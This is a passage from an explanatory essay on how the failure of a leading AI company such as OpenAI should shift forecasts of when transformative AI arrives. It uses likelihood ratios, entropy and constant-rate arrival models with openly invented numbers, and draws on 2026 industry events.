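Whether OpenAI's failure spread to other companies would depend largely on what happened to the data centres it uses. Suppose one cost $10 billion, of which its owner borrowed $7 billion. OpenAI pays $2.5 billion a year to use it, and the owner pays its lenders $1.8 billion a year. If OpenAI collapses and Anthropic takes over the building for $2 billion a year, the owner earns less but can still repay the loan, and the chips stay in use. But if the going rate has halved to $1.25 billion, the owner can't repay. The lenders lose money and are unlikely to fund the next data centre, even for a healthy customer.

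In late 2026 the first outcome looked more likely. Computing power was still scarce, and AI companies were already renting it from competitors. InterCapital, an investment site, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. Investors were also still distinguishing between AI companies. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above their offer price on 19 November, a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows over worries about AI. Anthropic's listing and SpaceX's in June were the two largest ever and together raised $156 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

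If OpenAI failed, Google could take on much of its work, but even Google's very large profits have limits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that in June Google planned to raise $80 billion in outside money for AI infrastructure. The five largest cloud companies were due to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026, according to the Bank for International Settlements, quoted in *Portents Of Doom*.

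Several of the same facts would have the opposite effect if the trouble began with the whole market. Anthropic could take over OpenAI's data centres only while its own investors and customers stayed. Either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, which makes it easy to move capacity to whoever needs it but also lets a company under pressure stop paying within three months. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, investors will use their price to value OpenAI and other private developers. Will Rhind, who runs the fund company GraniteShares, told Almazora that this could reset expectations for all of them. A bad quarter at Anthropic could therefore make it harder for OpenAI to raise money, even if nothing at OpenAI had changed.

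Chinese developers depend less on American investors. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Alibaba can pay for its models from its other businesses. Chinese developers also release many of their models for anyone to download, so copies would keep working even if the developer closed. In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek charged $5.22 to read a million tokens and write another million (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $30 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Businesses that lost access to an American model would have a cheaper substitute that is a few months behind the best models.

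It is less certain whether these developers could keep advancing the frontier on their own. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and American companies accuse some of the developers of training on the output of American models. If the American companies slowed down, the Chinese developers' progress might slow somewhat too. Models that people had already downloaded would still run on whatever chips were available, which would be cheap after a crash.

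A forecaster could tell fairly early whether a failure was spreading by watching the rental price of AI chips. If rents held steady after a large AI company failed, other customers would have taken its place. If rents fell sharply and Google, Microsoft and Amazon cut their building plans in the same months, the whole industry would be losing compute, and the delay would be much longer.

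## How far one company's failure should move a forecast

Suppose that OpenAI runs out of money in 2027 and closes, and that a forecaster had given transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. How far the forecast should move depends on the failure's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the failure if transformative AI will arrive by 2035 divided by its probability if it won't. Nobody has measured either probability, so the examples below use invented numbers.

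Suppose the company has a 40 per cent chance of failing if transformative AI arrives by 2035 and a 60 per cent chance if it does not. Out of 100 equally likely futures, transformative AI arrives by 2035 in 50, and the company fails in 20 of those. It also fails in 30 of the other 50. So transformative AI arrives by 2035 in 20 of the 50 futures where the company fails, or 40 per cent, and in 30 of the 50 where it survives, or 60 per cent.

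The company's failure therefore lowers the forecast by ten points and its survival raises it by ten. The two outcomes are equally likely here, so the new forecasts average back to 50 per cent. As with a general collapse of funding, the two movements have to cancel out:

forecast now = chance of failure × forecast after failure + chance of survival × forecast after survival

*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts someone would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to test how well AI models choose informative forecasting questions. Forecasters can also use it to check their own reactions. For example, a forecaster who is now at 50 per cent might expect to drop to 30 if a company fails and rise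 only to 55 if it survives. If they think the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 42.5, so either the current forecast is too high or the planned reaction to a failure is too strong.

An event that a forecaster already expects cannot move the forecast far. Suppose the company fails in 80 of the 100 futures. Even if those 80 include all 50 in which transformative AI does not arrive by 2035, it arrives in the other 30, so the forecast can't fall below 30 out of 80, or 37.5 per cent. Anyone as confident of an AI crash as Remmelt was in 2024 should therefore react less to one than somebody who did not expect one.

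### Why the company failed

The forecaster usually learns something about why the company failed. The table splits the same failure into three causes, again with invented numbers. The probabilities for the three causes add up to the 0.4 and 0.6 used above.

| What happens to the company | Probability if transformative AI arrives by 2035 | Probability if it does not | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
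| Fails because its models stopped improving | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Fails because rivals cut their prices | 0.18 | 0.16 | 53% |
| Fails because a rival's much better models took its customers | 0.12 | 0.04 | 75% |
| Survives | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |

Price wars are about equally likely whether transformative AI is near or far, so they should hardly move the forecast. If a company's models stop improving, that is much stronger evidence against arrival by 2035, because it is four times as likely to happen if transformative AI won't arrive by then.

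The forecast rises to 75 per cent if the company went bankrupt because it lost customers to a rival's much better models. Rivals are more likely to overtake a leading firm, as IBM overtook Remington Rand, when the technology is advancing quickly.

Someone who hears only that the company has failed should lower their forecast from 50 to 40 per cent. If rivals' price cuts turn out to be the cause, the forecast should rise to 53 per cent. Often the cause stays unclear. A forecaster who sees a 70 per cent chance that price cuts were responsible and a 30 per cent chance that the models had stopped improving should take the weighted average of the forecasts for those two causes, 53 and 20 per cent, which is 43 per cent.

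In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, blames AI companies' weak profits on two problems. He argues that the companies use such similar techniques and data that none can keep a lead, so they fight price wars. He also argues that the models are unreliable, and says studies have found little return on the money businesses spend on them. If a company fails because of price wars, the forecast should barely change. If it fails because its models are unreliable, the forecast should move later, though not by as much as if models had stopped improving. Marcus accepts that the models may be getting better, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing.

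The cause matters so much that learning it can be worth more than learning of the failure itself. Forecasters can measure this with entropy, which gives the uncertainty in a probability x:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

Uncertainty is 1 at a probability of 50 per cent and 0 at a probability of 0 or 100 per cent. Finding out only whether the company failed would move the forecast to 40 or 60 per cent, where uncertainty is 0.97, and so remove about 3 per cent of the forecaster's uncertainty about 2035. Finding out the cause as well would remove about 10 per cent on average.

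Skilled forecasters expect to learn even less from most single events. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about which events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how much each answer would change their forecast. One of the better questions was about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, and its answer would remove 1.68 per cent of their uncertainty on average. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, scored 6.34 per cent. The five best of the popular questions from forecasting websites scored below 0.3 per cent.

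These percentages don't carry over to transformative AI, because they concern extinction rather than arrival dates and come from only eight people. The disagreement is still informative. If the revenue event happened, the superforecasters would multiply their estimate of the risk by about 2.5, while a group of worried experts would multiply theirs by only 1.2, perhaps because they already expected AI to earn a great deal. For every question, at least one person would have learned little or nothing from the answer.

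### What the forecaster already knew

Most people who forecast AI follow its capabilities directly. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on why forecasts moved that year, draws on METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's capability index and data on AI companies. A forecaster who uses all of these risks counting the same evidence twice, because a company's finances partly reflect how good its models are.

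Suppose that in 2027 a forecaster sees from time horizons and benchmarks that models have stopped improving, and lowers the forecast for 2035 from 50 to 20 per cent. A year later a leading company fails because its models stopped improving. That failure has a likelihood ratio of one to four in the table, which would cut the forecast from 20 to 6 per cent. But the failure is mostly a consequence of the stall, which the forecaster has already counted.

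The probabilities of failure should be estimated given that models have already stalled. Perhaps half of companies in that position would fail even if transformative AI were still going to arrive by 2035, and 60 per cent would fail if it were not. Multiplying the odds of arrival by 0.5/0.6 lowers the forecast from 20 per cent to 17.

If OpenAI closed while measurements showed every leading company's models improving quickly, the forecaster could rule out the worst cause in the table. The remaining causes would leave the forecast about where it was or raise it.

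Two events together can also be evidence for something that neither supports alone. To allow for this, McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters for a separate forecast under each of the sixteen possible combinations of answers to four of their best questions. A forecaster can do the same on a smaller scale by writing down four forecasts in advance, one for each combination of whether models stall or keep improving and whether a company fails or survives.

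A company's failure is most informative about the things capability tests measure poorly. Tests show whether a model can do a task, but not whether it does the task cheaply enough to make a profit or whether businesses gain much from using it. Investors who have seen a company's accounts may know more about both. If a company with excellent models failed because customers found, after two years of use, that the models saved them no money, a forecaster should take that seriously, because AI has to change the economy to count as transformative.

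### Adding the delay

So far the failure has counted only as evidence about when the technology will arrive. It could also delay the technology, and how much that changes the forecast depends on the date the forecast is for.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, offers a simple way to think about how far a failure should move a forecast. Davidson was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. He treated the attempt to build it as a series of tries, each with some unknown chance of success. He started from a rule by the mathematician Laplace, under which the chance of success on the next try after N failures in a row is 1 ÷ (N + 2). AI research began in 1956, so counting each year as a try, 64 years without success gave a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year. Davidson rejected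 Laplace's rule for AGI because it implies a 50 per cent chance of success on the first try, and he used much lower starting chances instead.

The effect of lost funding on a forecast depends on what counts as a try at building AGI. If a try is a calendar year, a funding crash doesn't change the number of tries. If a try is a certain percentage increase in compute, a year in which compute stops growing contains none. With Davidson's central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent if he counted years, 8 per cent if he counted researchers' years of work and 15 per cent if he counted compute. He made these estimates before ChatGPT, so they are out of date, but they still show how much a forecast can depend on continued growth in compute and the number of researchers.

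In Davidson's method, the chance of success falls a little after each failed try. It is simpler to assume a constant rate of arrival. If the rate is 7 per cent a year from the start of 2027, the chance that transformative AI has arrived after t years is:

chance of arrival = 1 − e^(−0.07 × t)

Here e is about 2.718. Three years of progress give a 19 per cent chance that the technology arrives by the start of 2030. If a funding crash stops all progress for two of those years, only one counts, and the chance falls to 7 per cent. The table covers later dates and worse crashes.

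| Chance of arrival by the start of | No crash | Two-year standstill | Ten-year standstill | Half the rate, permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 19% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| 2035 | 43% | 34% | 0% | 24% |
| 2040 | 60% | 54% | 19% | 37% |
| 2050 | 80% | 77% | 60% | 55% |

A two-year standstill lowers the forecast for 2030 by 12 percentage points but the forecast for 2050 by only 3. The drop equals the original chance that transformative AI would arrive in the last two years before that date. If the rate of arrival is constant, this chance is smaller for later dates, because the technology will probably have arrived already. The 2050 forecast would fall much more for someone who thought arrival was most likely between 2048 and 2050.

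Todd guesses that a 50 per cent fall in AI shares would delay the technology by roughly two years, and one company's failure should usually delay it less. If rivals took over the company's customers, staff and chips within three months, the forecast chance of arrival by 2030 would fall by about one and a half percentage points, and the chance by 2050 by less than half a point.

The table probably overstates how far the 2030 forecast would fall, because it leaves out the data centres already under construction. If the two-year standstill began in 2030 instead of 2027, the 2030 forecast would stay at 19 per cent. The 2035 forecast would still fall from 43 to 34 per cent.

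To combine a failure's two effects, a forecaster first updates on what the failure indicates, then accounts for the delay it causes. In the opening example, the failure lowered the chance of transformative AI by 2035 from 50 to 40 per cent. If that 40 per cent assumes a constant rate of arrival from 2027, a two-year standstill lowers it to 32 per cent.

This works only if the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 leave out the harm the failure does. The company's collapse might itself cause transformative AI to miss 2035, and including those futures would raise the 0.6. To avoid counting them twice, the forecaster can choose both probabilities as if a government had replaced the company's spending.

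### When a forecast for 2050 should move

A lasting AI winter is one exception to the rule that distant forecasts should change less than near ones. In the table, a ten-year standstill lowers the 2050 forecast from 80 to 60 per cent, and a permanent halving of the rate lowers it to 55. One company's bankruptcy is unlikely to cause either. For that to happen, investors would have to give up on the whole field, and governments and companies with other income, such as Google, would have to stop paying for research too.

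A failure can also move distant forecasts a long way by changing a forecaster's opinion of the method. Suppose a forecaster is 75 per cent confident that current methods can lead to transformative AI. If they can, the arrival rate is 10 per cent a year from 2027. If they cannot, researchers need a new approach, and the rate is only 2 per cent. Then a leading company fails for a reason that is four times as likely if the methods are inadequate. Confidence in the methods falls from 75 to 43 per cent, with these effects:

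| Chance of arrival by the start of | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 21% | 14% |
| 2035 | 45% | 32% |
| 2050 | 77% | 60% |

Here the forecast for 2050 falls by more points than the forecast for 2030, the opposite of what happens after a short delay. The chance of arrival by 2050 is 90 per cent if current methods work and 37 per cent if they do not, so the 2050 forecast depends heavily on whether they work. The chance of arrival by 2030 is low either way.

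These numbers are based on the assumption that a new approach would take decades to find. The 2 per cent rate means an average wait of 50 years, but the Fifth Generation's goal arrived by another method after about 30. At a rate of 5 per cent, the same failure would lower the 2050 forecast by only 7 points, from 85 to 78 per cent. A forecaster who thinks another method would soon succeed should lower the forecast much less.

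### Questions to ask about a failure

A company's own explanation of its failure is a poor guide, as Teledesic's was, so it helps to look at what its customers and investors did next. OpenAI's trouble in late 2026 has several possible causes. Landymore describes Anthropic winning business customers with its agents and coding tools while OpenAI concentrated on consumers, who brought in less money relative to their cost. One investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing. These accounts suggest that a rival was taking OpenAI's customers and money. But another investor said that the "air has come out of the bubble", which would affect every AI company. A forecaster would have to give some weight to both explanations.

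After an AI company fails, a forecaster can check whether total spending on AI fell. If rivals rent the failed company's chips, the field loses very little. Epoch AI's data showed global AI computing capacity doubling every seven months in 2026. If capacity were still growing at about that pace two years after the failure, when most of the data centres ordered beforehand would have opened, the forecaster could put the delay close to zero.

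How far one company's failure should move a forecast depends on whether its rivals keep improving. The best model from any company is a better guide than the failed company's last one, just as Waymo was a better guide to robotaxis than Argo. It may take six months or more to see whether rivals are still improving, because they need time to train new models. If their models stall too, the company probably failed for a reason that affects the whole field.

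A company's failure can move a forecast up or down, depending on why it failed and what happened in the rest of the field. If price cuts ruined the company and rivals took over its chips within three months, a 50 per cent forecast for 2035 would rise to about 52 per cent. If its models had stopped improving and spending across the field stayed flat for two years, the forecast would fall to about 15 per cent.

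How far one company's failure should move a forecast depends on the year being forecast. For 2030, the most useful thing to know is how many data centres companies have already paid for. For 2050, it is whether the failure gives any reason to doubt that current methods can work, and whether anyone would still be funding AI research ten years later.
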